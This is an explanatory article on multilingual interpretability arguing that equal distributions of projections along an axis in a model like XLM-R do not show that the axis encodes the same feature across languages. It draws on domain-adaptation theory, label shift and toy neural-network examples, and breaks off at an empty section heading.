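# Why equal distributions along an axis do not show that a language model encodes the same feature across languages

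## Axes, features and languages inside a model

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages with one set of weights. XLM-R, from Facebook's AI laboratory, is a much-studied example. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on web text in 100 languages by hiding some of the words in each passage and having the network predict them. The input doesn't label the language of the passage, so anything XLM-R computes about the language has to come from the text.

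If a model's languages share internal representations, one analysis of the model can cover all of them, as Bogdanov and Huang (2026) note in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. Otherwise, researchers have to repeat the analysis for each language. A monitor that relies on an internal direction found in English text will work on Swahili text only if the direction has the same function there. Partial sharing can also cause problems. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied 28 language pairs in three models and warn that leftover structure between languages may cause unintended effects in one language when someone monitors or edits the model in another.

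### Tokens, vectors and projections

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. XLM-R has one vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for all its languages. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens around it. It adds the update to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later layers use as input. The smaller "base" version of XLM-R has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Because every layer uses the surrounding tokens, the word "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. After the last layer, the network converts the vectors into probabilities for the tokens missing from the text.

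The 768 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 768 dimensions. An axis is a direction in that space, written as a vector a of length one. The projection of a token onto the axis is the single number

z = a·(h − μ)

where h is the token's vector at some layer, μ is a mean vector that serves as the origin, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. With two coordinates in place of 768, a token with h − μ = (3, 4) has z = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the axis (0.6, 0.8), and z = 0 on the axis (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it. The same vector therefore yields a different reading for each direction, and the direction need not line up with any one of the original coordinates. The formula is standard: Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses it in seven models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters to place text on a scale that runs from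 one language to another.

The choice of μ matters only for comparing the languages' averages. Subtracting each language's own mean removes any difference between those averages, so a later comparison cannot detect it, whereas subtracting one common mean from every language only moves the zero point.

Computing z for each of 250,000 Spanish tokens and counting how often each value occurs gives the marginal distribution of Spanish on that axis. This distribution includes nouns and verbs, singulars and plurals, and the first and last words of a text. A feature is any property of the input that a model may represent, such as grammatical number or position in the text. Keeping only the plural nouns gives a class-conditional distribution, which is the distribution of z over the tokens that share one value of a feature.

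### Two senses of "encodes"

When researchers write that an axis encodes grammatical number, they may mean that z varies with number. For example, plural tokens may tend to have high values and singular tokens low ones, so that an observer could usually guess the number from z. Or they may mean that later layers use z as information about number, so that a high z on the subject raises the probability of a plural verb. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its main distinctions, between information that an observer can decode from a representation and information that downstream computation uses.

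Philosophers of cognitive science make the same distinction. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it bears information about the property (the Information Criterion) and the system uses that information to perform its task (the Use Criterion). *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares these criteria with a similar account of its own, and uses a street map of Toronto to show why carrying information is not enough. The map carries information about both the streets and the kind of ink the printer had in stock. People use the information about the streets to find their way, but not the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

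Trained networks often encode information they do not use. Hu and colleagues point to experiments from 2021 in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and to others in which the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's vectors) did not track how much the property mattered for the model's behaviour. There is also a general reason to expect this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as estimating mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and derives under a mild assumption that a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If so, the presence of that information reveals very little about the model, since the raw text contains it too. A single axis can carry much less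 information than the full set of vectors, so finding grammatical number on one axis is more informative than finding it somewhere in the sentence, but it still shows only what an observer could decode.

### Language-sensitive and language-neutral axes

The terms language-sensitive and language-neutral, as used from here on, come from Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They call an axis or a larger subspace language-sensitive if the projection onto it has high mutual information with the language of the input, and language-neutral if the mutual information is low. For a single axis this is

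I(Z; L) = H(L) − H(L | Z)

H(L) is the uncertainty about the language before observing z, in bits, and H(L | Z) is the average uncertainty after observing it. Suppose the input is equally likely to be Spanish or Chinese, so H(L) is one bit, and z is either "high" or "low". If z is high for 30% of tokens in each language, observing it leaves the uncertainty at one bit, so the mutual information is zero. If z is high for 80% of Spanish tokens and 20% of Chinese tokens, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits and the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. If z is high for all Spanish tokens and no Chinese tokens, the mutual information is one bit.

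This definition of a language-neutral axis refers only to the projection and the language label, not to any feature. An axis that carried only random noise, drawn from the same normal distribution in every language, would count as perfectly language-neutral. Calling an axis neutral therefore describes how projections onto it are distributed and leaves open what it encodes, in either sense of "encodes".

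Chang and colleagues set no threshold between high and low, and leave a rigorous measurement of language-sensitivity to later work. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) compute language-sensitivity scores for each coordinate of the vectors in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They use the scores only to pick out the 100 coordinates per layer that best distinguish Portuguese, Spanish and French.

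Martins and Dunn's main result is a reason not to call whole layers "neutral", though earlier studies had often described the middle layers of multilingual models as language-agnostic. Martins and Dunn trained a classifier on sentence vectors from each of the 16 layers, using 5,000 sentences for each of about 200 languages. It identified the language well at every layer, with an average F1 score between 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Deleting the obvious language directions does not make a layer neutral either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated the directions that separate eleven languages in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and removed them from the vectors. A new probe trained on the remaining vectors still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

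These results are compatible with many neutral axes. A layer with 2,048 dimensions has room for both neutral axes and axes that carry information about the language. Two axes can also each have zero mutual information with the language but together identify it fairly well, for instance if their projections rise together in Spanish and move in opposite directions in Chinese.

### Sorting axes by mean and variance

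Chang and colleagues sort axes into five kinds by the mean and variance of z in each language. Two of these kinds are neutral. In the first, the means are equal and the variance is low in every language. Such an axis probably holds little relevant information, although they caution that variance is an imperfect guide to what matters downstream. In the second, the means are equal, the variance is similarly high in every language, and the distributions are also alike. Equal means and variances do not guarantee similar distributions. For example, a language whose tokens fall half at −1 and half at +1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so does a language whose tokens follow a standard normal distribution, but a few values of z would be enough to tell the two apart.

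The remaining kinds of axis are language-sensitive. On some, z varies a great deal in one language and hardly at all in another, as would be expected if a feature varies in the first language and is fixed in the second. On others, the variance is similarly high in both languages but the means differ, so the two look like shifted copies of the same distribution. The shift may come from a real difference in how a feature is distributed in the two languages, from imperfect alignment, or from the axis encoding entirely different features in each. On a final kind of axis, the means differ and z is nearly constant within each language. Chang and colleagues saw little evidence of such axes. They used linear discriminant analysis, which favours large differences between groups and small differences within them, to find axes that separate languages, and even these axes showed shifted distributions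 with considerable variance.

Mean and variance only roughly approximate the definition. Mutual information does not depend on units, so an axis on which all values are tiny can still carry information about the language if those values differ systematically between languages.

### How alike the languages look in XLM-R

The evidence for this classification comes from one model, the base version of XLM-R, which has 270 million parameters. Chang and colleagues used 88 languages that appear in both the model's training data and OSCAR, a collection of cleaned web pages. For each language, they ran 512 sequences of 512 tokens through the model and recorded about 262,000 token vectors at every layer (fewer for Javanese and Sundanese, for which OSCAR had too little text).

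The vectors of one language form a cloud in the 768-dimensional space. Its centre is the language's mean. Its shape, to a first approximation, is an ellipsoid, which the covariance matrix K describes: the variance of z along any axis a is aᵀKa. To compare the shapes for languages A and B, Chang and colleagues took a distance between covariance matrices from Bonnabel and Sepulchre (2008), in *Riemannian Metric and Geometric Mean for Positive Semidefinite Matrices of Fixed Rank*:

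distance(K_A, K_B) = √( Σ log² λᵢ )

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. Each is the variance of B divided by the variance of A along one of 768 suitably chosen directions. Where the two languages vary equally, λ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A direction where B has twice the variance of A counts as much as one where it has half. Changing the coordinate system for all the vectors does not change the distance, which is desirable because the network's own coordinates have no special status in the comparison. The distance does not depend on the means.

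Chang and colleagues made the distances between languages easier to interpret by comparing them with the effects of rotation and scaling. They rotated each language's ellipsoid by a fixed angle in 384 randomly chosen planes at once and measured the distance between the original and the rotated copy. They also measured the distance after multiplying or dividing the spread along every principal direction by a fixed factor. In layer eight, the distance between Spanish and Chinese was equivalent to a rotation of two degrees or scaling by a factor of 1.53. In layers six to eleven, the average distance over all pairs of languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees or scaling by a factor of less than 1.6.

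The middle layers of XLM-R give the languages similar shapes, but variance along a given axis can still differ twofold between them. The stretching factor makes this difference easier to see than "less than five degrees" does, because a factor of 1.6 in spread is a factor of about 2.6 in variance, applied along every principal direction. The two figures are compatible because the clouds are much longer in some directions than in others, so a small rotation can greatly change the variance along a short axis. For example, if an ellipse has variance 1,000 along one axis and 1 along the other, turning it by two degrees raises the variance along the original short axis from 1 to about 2.2.

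The comparison also does not take into account which vector belongs to which token. Shuffling the Spanish vectors at random among the Spanish tokens would leave the covariance matrix unchanged. Chang and colleagues recognised that matching distributions do not show which feature is encoded, so they also examined axes for two specific features, part of speech and position in the text, and measured how shifting one language's vectors towards the mean of another's changes the output.

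It is unclear how far the result generalises. XLM-R is an older model that fills in hidden words, whereas most current language models predict the next word. Of the 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European and only two are African, and Chang and colleagues concede that this may have led them to overestimate the similarity.

Newer models can have a different geometry. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 next-word models with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer where one common measure of sharing between languages was highest. In XGLM, another multilingual family, the variance was spread over thousands of directions. Where two directions dominated, a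 probe could identify the language from them no better than chance, but from the remaining directions it was right 96 to 99% of the time. A method that keeps only the directions of highest variance would therefore make Qwen3 appear language-neutral based on two dimensions out of thousands. The distance that Chang and colleagues used avoids this problem because it gives every direction equal weight. However, its conversion into degrees does not carry over, because in a cloud as elongated as Qwen3's, a much smaller rotation would produce the same distance.

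## What equal distributions leave undetermined

Chang and colleagues classify axes by how projections vary at a single layer, but they note in an appendix that later layers may extract features from those projections differently for different languages. Text in languages A and B can therefore have the same distribution along an axis while the axis encodes one feature for downstream processing in A and another in B. The distributions alone are not enough to tell whether an axis, language-sensitive or language-neutral, carries the same feature in two languages. Chang and colleagues tried to avoid this confound by testing named features such as part of speech.

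The confound affects both senses of "encodes". Even when the distributions are equal, an axis may vary with grammatical number in language A and with something else in language B, which an observer could discover by labelling the tokens. It may also vary with number in both languages while later layers use it in only one. How later layers use an axis depends on their weights, but how z relates to a feature is a question about probabilities that simple algebra can answer.

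### Splitting a distribution by feature

For any feature f, the marginal distribution of z in a language is a weighted sum of class-conditional distributions:

p(z | language) = Σ_f p(f | language) · p(z | f, language)

For grammatical number, the sum has two terms. One is the share of plural tokens multiplied by the distribution of z among plural tokens, and the other is the same product for singular tokens. Two languages have equal marginals if their sums agree at every value of z, even if the individual terms differ.

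Let m(z) be the marginal distribution of projections in both languages, and let r(z) be the share of tokens with projection z that are plural. The marginal does not constrain r, which can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The overall share of plurals is the average of r(z) over m, and the plural tokens have the distribution r(z)m(z) divided by that share. Plural tokens contribute r(z)m(z) to the marginal and singular tokens contribute (1 − r(z))m(z), so the total is m(z) whatever r is.

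The function r can be completely different in each language. Suppose 1,000 tokens in each language have a projection between 0.9 and 1.1. The tokens in A could all be plural and those in B all singular, and a histogram of z would look the same for both languages.

### Reversed signs and different features

Suppose that half the nouns in each language are plural. In language A, the projections of plural nouns are normally distributed around +1 and those of singular nouns around −1, both with standard deviation 0.5. In language B, the two means are swapped. Both languages therefore have the same marginal distribution, with two humps, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25, so the mutual information between z and the language is zero. Under the classification by mean and variance, this is a language-neutral axis with high variance in both languages, which is where a researcher would look for shared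 features.

A probe fitted in A would label a noun plural if z is above 0. It is wrong only if a noun lies more than two standard deviations from its group's mean, toward the other group, so it is right 97.7% of the time in A. In B, the same probe is right about only 2.3% of nouns, those that fall on the other group's side of 0. A noun with z = 0.5 has a 98% probability of being plural in A and a 2% probability in B.

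An observer who also knows whether each noun is singular or plural can use z to tell the languages apart. A plural noun with z near +1 almost certainly comes from A, and one with z near −1 from B. Knowing the grammatical number raises the information z provides about the language from zero to about 0.9 bits, out of a possible one bit.

The example uses a symmetrical distribution, but the problem also arises with lopsided ones. In any continuous distribution, exchanging the value at the 10th percentile with the value at the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on reverses the order of the values but leaves their distribution unchanged. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, study maps of this kind, called measure-preserving automorphisms, because they cause errors in systems that convert one type of data into another without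 seeing matched pairs. Such a system learns a conversion whose outputs have the right overall distribution. If the correct conversion meets that requirement, it still does when any measure-preserving automorphism is applied to the inputs first. Shrestha and colleagues show that this happens in trained networks. When several existing methods had to convert handwritten digits into rotated ones, they turned a 7 into a different digit.

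The axis may not encode number in B at all. In many languages, verbs mark both number and tense. In A, plural verbs centre on +1 and singular verbs on −1, as before. In B, past-tense verbs centre on +1 and present-tense verbs on −1, half the verbs are in the past tense, and number is independent of tense. The marginals again match exactly. The number probe from A falls to 50% accuracy in B. If half the verbs there are plural, no other rule based only on z would do better, because z contains no information about number in B. In the reversed case, by contrast, a new probe fitted in B would reach 97.7%.

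Real features are seldom independent, so intermediate results are hard to interpret. If 70% of past-tense verbs and 30% of present-tense verbs in B were plural, the number probe from A would be right about 69% of the time in B, even though the axis there varies only with tense.

### A counterexample from domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in unsupervised domain adaptation, where they have labelled examples from a source dataset and unlabelled examples from a target dataset, and want a classifier that works on the target. A popular method trains a network to produce representations with the same distribution in both datasets while fitting a classifier to the source labels. Researchers hope that a classifier that makes few errors on the source will also make few on the target.

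Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a one-dimensional example in which this fails completely. The source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. The target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. The two sets of inputs do not overlap, and a single rule classifies both perfectly by outputting 1 when x is between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 otherwise.

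Now apply a function g that adds 1 to any input up to 0 and subtracts 1 from any input above 0. The source inputs move to the interval from 0 to 1, and so do the target inputs, so both representations have exactly the same uniform distribution. However, the source items with label 1 now occupy the upper half of the interval, and the target items with label 1 occupy the lower half. At every z the correct labels are opposite, apart from the single boundary point. Any classifier that outputs 0 or 1 is therefore wrong about exactly one of the two datasets at each z, and averaging over the interval gives

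error(source) + error(target) = 1

A classifier that labels every source item correctly mislabels every target item, while one that always outputs 1 mislabels half of each dataset.

The representation causes this failure, since a single rule worked before g made the distributions equal. The function g applies the same formula to every input, without a label for the dataset, so a network that processes all its inputs with one set of weights can produce a reversed encoding.

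After the counterexample, Zhao and colleagues show that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two distributions, and the average disagreement between the two datasets' correct labels at the same z. Making the distributions equal removes the distance but does not reduce the disagreement, which is 1 in the counterexample, the largest value possible.

These results are about systems trained to make two distributions match. XLM-R had no such objective, and its later layers receive the whole vector, including information about the language, rather than only the projection onto one axis. Only the mathematics carries over, and it applies to a probe or any other rule whose only input is z.

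### When a feature is more common in one language

In the examples so far, equal distributions were compatible with a shared feature but did not show that there was one. If the feature is more frequent in one language than in the other, equal distributions are evidence that it is not shared.

Suppose that 30% of tokens are plural in A and 60% in B, and that z has the same distribution in both. Take any rule that labels a token plural or singular from z alone. Because the distributions are equal, the rule labels the same share q of tokens plural in each language. In A, the true share is 0.3. If q is larger, at least q − 0.3 of the tokens must be singulars that the rule labels plural, and if q is smaller, the rule must miss at least 0.3 − q of them. Its error rate in A is therefore at least |q − 0.3|, and in B at least |q − 0.6| by the same reasoning. Adding the two gives

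error(A) + error(B) ≥ |q − 0.3| + |q − 0.6| ≥ 0.3

The last step holds because the distances from q to two points always add up to at least the distance between those points. At least one of the languages therefore has an error rate of 15% or more. The two error rates can add up to exactly 0.3. For example, a rule that labels 30% of tokens plural might make no errors in A and miss half the plurals in B.

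*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general result for two groups of people rather than two languages. If a classifier gives positive predictions at equal rates in both groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. For shares of 30% and 60%, this bound is 0.3, while the corresponding bound from Zhao and colleagues, which uses a different measure of distance, is only about 0.03. Both bounds are zero in the sign-reversed example because the plural shares are equal, so they don't guarantee any error there. A probe can fail across languages because the class frequencies differ, because the classes lie in different places along the axis, or for both reasons.

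Zhao and colleagues also observed that making distributions equal can reduce accuracy in practice. They trained networks to make the representations of different digit datasets indistinguishable, even though the datasets contained the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target dataset rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source dataset's training data kept improving.

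What would an axis look like if it did encode number in the same way in both languages? Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an identity that helps to answer this, again for groups of people. For languages, with π_A and π_B as the shares of plural tokens, it becomes

p(z | A) − p(z | B) = π_A · [p(z | plural, A) − p(z | plural, B)] + (1 − π_A) · [p(z | singular, A) − p(z | singular, B)] + (π_A − π_B) · [p(z | plural, B) − p(z | singular, B)]

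If the axis is shared, plural tokens have the same distribution in both languages, and so do singular tokens, so the first two bracketed terms are zero. The remaining term is the difference in frequency multiplied by the difference between the plural and singular distributions. It is zero only if the frequencies are equal or the axis does not distinguish plural from singular. With frequencies of 30% and 60%, an axis that has the same distribution in both languages, both overall and within each class, therefore carries no information about number. Smola and Smola reach a parallel conclusion about fairness, that when an outcome is more common in one group than in the other, features with the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each outcome, have no predictive value.

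With plurals at +1 and singulars at −1 in both languages, the means would be −0.4 in A and +0.2 in B, and the variances 1.09 and 1.21. The two distributions would look like the shifted ones that Chang and colleagues class as language-sensitive, although the threshold at 0 would tell singulars from plurals correctly 97.7% of the time in each language. They expect language-sensitive axes to reflect differences in topic between the languages' text collections, and such differences could easily change how often a feature occurs. Unequal marginals are therefore not evidence that an axis encodes different features in the two languages.

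The size of the difference matters. In this example, an observer who saw one token, equally likely to come from either language, could guess the language correctly about 64% of the time. The mutual information between z and the language is less than 0.07 bits, because z carries information about the language only through number, which supplies 0.067 bits. Without a fixed threshold for "low" mutual information, researchers might disagree about whether the axis is language-neutral or language-sensitive. The argument against sharing applies in full only if the marginals are equal, or at least much closer than one would expect from the difference in frequency.

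*On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020) applies the same reasoning to languages. In its setting, a system converts sentences from two source languages into a common representation, then translates both into a third language with one decoder. If the representations have the same distribution for both source languages, the decoder's outputs do too. But the correct translations may have different distributions, for instance because the training texts for one language pair cover many more subjects than those for the other. The sum of the two translation error rates is then at least the total variation distance between the distributions of correct translations, minus any remaining total variation distance between the distributions of representations. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities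 that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. More data or computing power would not remove the error, because the bound does not depend on how the system learned.

### What equality does establish

If z has the same distribution in two languages, then so does anything that a fixed rule computes from z alone. If a component of a later layer received only this projection, its outputs would have the same distribution in both languages, and it could not identify the language of a token. Later layers therefore cannot use the axis to choose an output language, for example, unless they combine it with other information.

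Equal distributions can also help refute a hypothesis about a feature if the researcher knows how frequent the feature is in each language. The share of plurals in a language is the average of r(z) over the marginal distribution of z. If the marginals are equal but the shares differ, r must differ between the languages, so some projections must have a different probability of being plural in each language. If the shares are equal but the marginals differ, the distribution of z must differ between the languages for plurals, for singulars, or for both. A researcher could make the shares roughly equal by using translations of the same sentences, though translation preserves some features better than others. Grammatical number is difficult to match between Spanish and Chinese because Chinese nouns mostly do not mark it.

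If both the shares and the marginals are equal, the comparison does not show whether the model encodes number the same way in both languages. A shared encoding would produce this result, but so would the reversed encoding and the axis that carries tense in B. A researcher who already thought sharing likely has no reason to change that view, but the comparison gives no evidence for it over these alternatives.

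### Comparing several axes jointly

Comparing the joint distribution over several axes is a stricter test, because the relations between the axes also have to match. Suppose plural nouns tend to have high values on two axes in A, so the two projections have a correlation of +0.4. If only one of the axes is reversed in B, the correlation becomes −0.4 and the joint distributions differ, although each axis by itself still has the same distribution in both languages.

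If B reverses both axes, the correlation is +0.4 again. With symmetrical distributions, the joint distributions match and the encoding of number is reversed on both axes. More dimensions exclude more of these alternatives but also make new ones possible. For vectors with a normal distribution and covariance matrix K, measured from their mean, any map of the form

h → K^(1/2) Q K^(−1/2) h

leaves the distribution exactly as it was, where Q is any rotation. In 768 dimensions, a rotation has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free angles. The distance between covariance matrices that Chang and colleagues computed for XLM-R would be zero for every one of these maps, even for vectors that do not have a normal distribution.

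Vectors from real models form clusters and curves that most rotations would disturb, so matching the full joint distribution would exclude many more alternatives than matching the covariance does. Some alternatives would still remain, because Shrestha and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has measure-preserving automorphisms, which move points around but leave the distribution unchanged.

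The distributions of whole vectors do not match across languages in the models probed by Martins and Dunn and by Punglia and colleagues, since the language remained easy to identify. The distributions can therefore match jointly only on a selection of axes, and using few axes leaves fewer relations to check.

### Matching within each class

Given this decomposition, a researcher can compare the two languages more directly by matching plurals with plurals and singulars with singulars, instead of comparing all tokens in A with all tokens in B. This distinguishes the sign-reversed axis from a shared one, because plurals on the sign-reversed axis centre on +1 in A and −1 in B. It also exposes the axis that carries tense in B, because plurals in B have two humps along that axis instead of one.

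Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, worked out what this kind of matching guarantees for classifiers that move between datasets. Their condition, generalized label shift, is that the representation has the same distribution in both datasets within every class. The classes can have different frequencies. If the condition holds, any classifier based on the representation satisfies

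error(source) + error(target) ≤ 2 × (largest error rate for any class in the source)

In the example with plurals at +1 and singulars at −1 in both languages, the threshold at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of each class in A. Its error rates in A and B therefore add up to at most 4.6%, whether 30%, 60% or 90% of B's tokens are plural. Equal marginals do not guarantee a similar bound, since the two error rates add up to 100% in the sign-reversed example.

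Matching within classes is not sufficient, because a representation that gives every input the same value satisfies the condition, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues note, but contains no information about the input. The guarantee is useful only if a classifier also has a low error rate for every class in one of the languages. So for an axis to encode grammatical number in the same way in A and B, plurals and singulars must have different distributions within A, and each must match its counterpart in B.

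The comparison also requires labels in both languages, which the target datasets in domain adaptation lack. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore derive a weaker test that needs only the class frequencies. The test weights each source class by its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. If 30% of tokens are plural in A, the source, and 60% in B, the target, each plural token from A counts twice and each singular token counts about 0.57 times (0.4/0.7). If the class-conditional distributions match, the reweighted distribution for A must equal the unweighted distribution for B. A shared axis would therefore pass this test even if the class frequencies differed between the languages, although it would fail a comparison of marginals.

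In their experiments on digit datasets, they removed 70% of the source examples for half the digits. Ordinary matching then gave an average accuracy of 83.2% on the target, while matching the reweighted distribution, using the true frequencies, gave 94.4%. Without the weights, the network tended to merge digits that were more common in the target with less common ones, which made the overall distributions equal by confusing the classes.

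But the reweighted test still compares distributions summed over the classes. In the sign-reversed example, the two classes are equally common in each language, so all the weights are 1 and the test becomes the ordinary comparison of marginals, which the example passes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the test is sufficient if the representation space also divides into separate regions, one for each class, that are the same in both datasets. The reversed axis violates this condition because plurals occupy the positive half in A and the negative half in B. Detecting the violation requires labelled examples from B or other information about where its classes lie.

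Shrestha and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the remaining ambiguity between datasets. One is to match the distributions for many classes at once, because a map that scrambles the data is unlikely to preserve all of them. For languages, this could mean comparing plural past-tense verbs, singular past-tense verbs and so on, which would require more labels. The other is to use a single matched pair of examples, such as a word and its translation. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one pair is enough, with probability one, if the correct map between the datasets has a particular sparse structure, in which each input coordinate affects only some of the outputs. Before relying on the theorem, a researcher would need separate evidence that the map between a language model's vectors for two languages has that structure.

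Even a perfect match within classes concerns only the features that define the classes. Plural nouns in both languages may have the same distribution around +1, but among them a higher z could indicate a more frequent word in A and an animate noun in B. The axis would then encode a different second feature in each language, in addition to number. A match for number also doesn't show whether the model uses z as information about number. Spanish verbs agree in number with their subjects and Swedish verbs do not, so even if plural subjects centre on +1 in both languages, that value could help later layers predict the form of a Spanish verb but not a Swedish one.

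## How one set of weights can use the same axis differently in each language

A multilingual model applies the same weights to every language, but a given value of z can still have different effects in Spanish and Chinese because the later layers of trained language models are not linear. If they were, z would have the same effect in both languages, and the later layers could not use one axis for two features.

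### When everything downstream is linear

Suppose that the later layers do no more than multiply the vector h by a fixed matrix W and add a fixed vector b. The result is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

s = Wh + b

Moving h by a step δ along the axis a changes the scores from s to W(h + δa) + b = s + δWa. The change, δWa, does not depend on h, so it cannot depend on the language. If the step raises the scores of plural verbs by 0.7 in one Spanish sentence, it raises the scores of those same verbs by 0.7 in every sentence of every language. The other components of h can add a constant to each score, which may differ between languages, but they cannot affect how the scores change with z.

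A linear network could still encode grammatical number on the axis in language A and tense on the same axis in language B. But past tense in B would then raise the scores of plural verbs, unless signals on other axes cancelled the effect.

The last step of a real language model is linear in this way, since the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get the scores. Much of the theory of "concept directions" concerns this step. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises a result by Park and colleagues: adding the direction for one concept steers the model towards that concept without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it, as English versus French can vary independently of male versus female. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*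 that the guarantee covers only the last layer. Citing it for the middle layers, where most claims about shared features apply, goes beyond what Park and colleagues proved.

### A network with two neurons

One nonlinear layer is enough to make the effect of z depend on the language. Let the vector have two components at right angles to each other. The first is z, which lies between −1 and 1 and has the same distribution in both languages. The second, ℓ, marks the language: it is +1 in A and −1 in B. Two neurons receive both components:

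n₁ = ReLU(z + 2ℓ − 1)

n₂ = ReLU(z − 2ℓ − 1)

The ReLU activation function returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds n₁ to the score for plural verbs and n₂ to the score for past-tense verbs.

In A, where ℓ = 1, the first neuron computes ReLU(z + 1), which equals z + 1 because z is never below −1. The second computes ReLU(z − 3), which is always 0. In B, where ℓ = −1, the first neuron computes ReLU(z − 3) and the second computes ReLU(z + 1), so the two neurons swap roles.

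| Language | Score | z = −0.5 | z = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | plural verb | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| A | past-tense verb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | plural verb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | past-tense verb | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |

The axis is perfectly language-neutral and both languages use the same weights, but z affects only number in language A and only tense in language B. The network handles both languages correctly if its earlier layers write number to the axis in A and tense in B.

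The language component ℓ acts as a switch by keeping one neuron's input in the range where its output is 0. If ℓ is set to 0, both neurons receive z − 1, which is never positive, so z has no effect. Comparing the distributions of z would not reveal this dependence on ℓ, because ℓ lies on a different axis. Real models have the information that such a switch requires, since probes can usually identify the language from the whole vector.

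The switch can also be partly on. At ℓ = 0.5, the first neuron computes ReLU(z), so it outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A sentence that mixes two languages might therefore show a weaker effect than a sentence in one language.

The sign-reversed axis from the earlier example, with plurals at +1 in A and at −1 in B, needs only a different second neuron. Let the plural score be

ReLU(z + 2ℓ − 1) + ReLU(−z − 2ℓ − 1)

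The score equals z + 1 in A and 1 − z in B. Plurals score 2 and singulars score 0 in both languages, so the model's verb agreement would not show that the encoding is reversed.

### How language can alter the use of an axis in a transformer

XLM-R and the other models discussed here are transformers, in which at least four mechanisms could have this effect.

One is the activation function. Each layer contains thousands of neurons like the two above, though often with a smoother function than ReLU. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found a language switch of this kind in the very small, English-centred model Pythia 70M. One neuron is active on German text, and neurons in later layers recognise and continue short token sequences common in German only if that neuron is active. Fixing the German neuron at its average value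 on English text raised the model's prediction loss on German text by more than 10%. On 189 three-token German sequences, the loss more than doubled. Most of that increase came through later layers rather than from the neuron's direct effect on the output scores.

Quirke and colleagues' result shows that training can produce neurons whose response depends on a separate language signal. The model first learned to continue the German sequences without the German neuron, and only later, gradually, came to rely on it. Because they selected sequences for which the German neuron mattered, the result does not show how common such switches are. It also does not show that one axis has two uses.

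A single language neuron may matter much less in larger models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, so it may spread the same information over more of them.

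Attention, the operation by which a token collects information from other tokens, can make the effect of z depend on language without an activation function. The model computes a query vector from the token that is collecting information and a key vector from each token it might collect from. The dot product of the two is the attention score. Because each vector is a linear function of its token's representation, the score is a sum of products, and one of them can be

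c · ℓ · z

where ℓ comes from the collecting token, z from the other token, and c from the weights. Suppose that c = 2 and that a verb can attend to two nouns, one with z = +1 and one with z = −1. In A, the scores are +2 and −2, and the model's conversion of scores into weights gives the first noun 98% of the attention. In B, the signs change and the second noun gets 98%. The verb would then take its number from a different noun in each language.

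Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size before the next computation, which mainly changes how large an effect a step along the axis has. If vectors in B are typically twice as long as those in A, the same step has about half the effect in B. The axis could therefore seem less important in B even though later layers use it for the same purpose.

The last mechanism is the output vocabulary, which can make even identical changes in the scores look different.

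### Comparing contrasts instead of tokens

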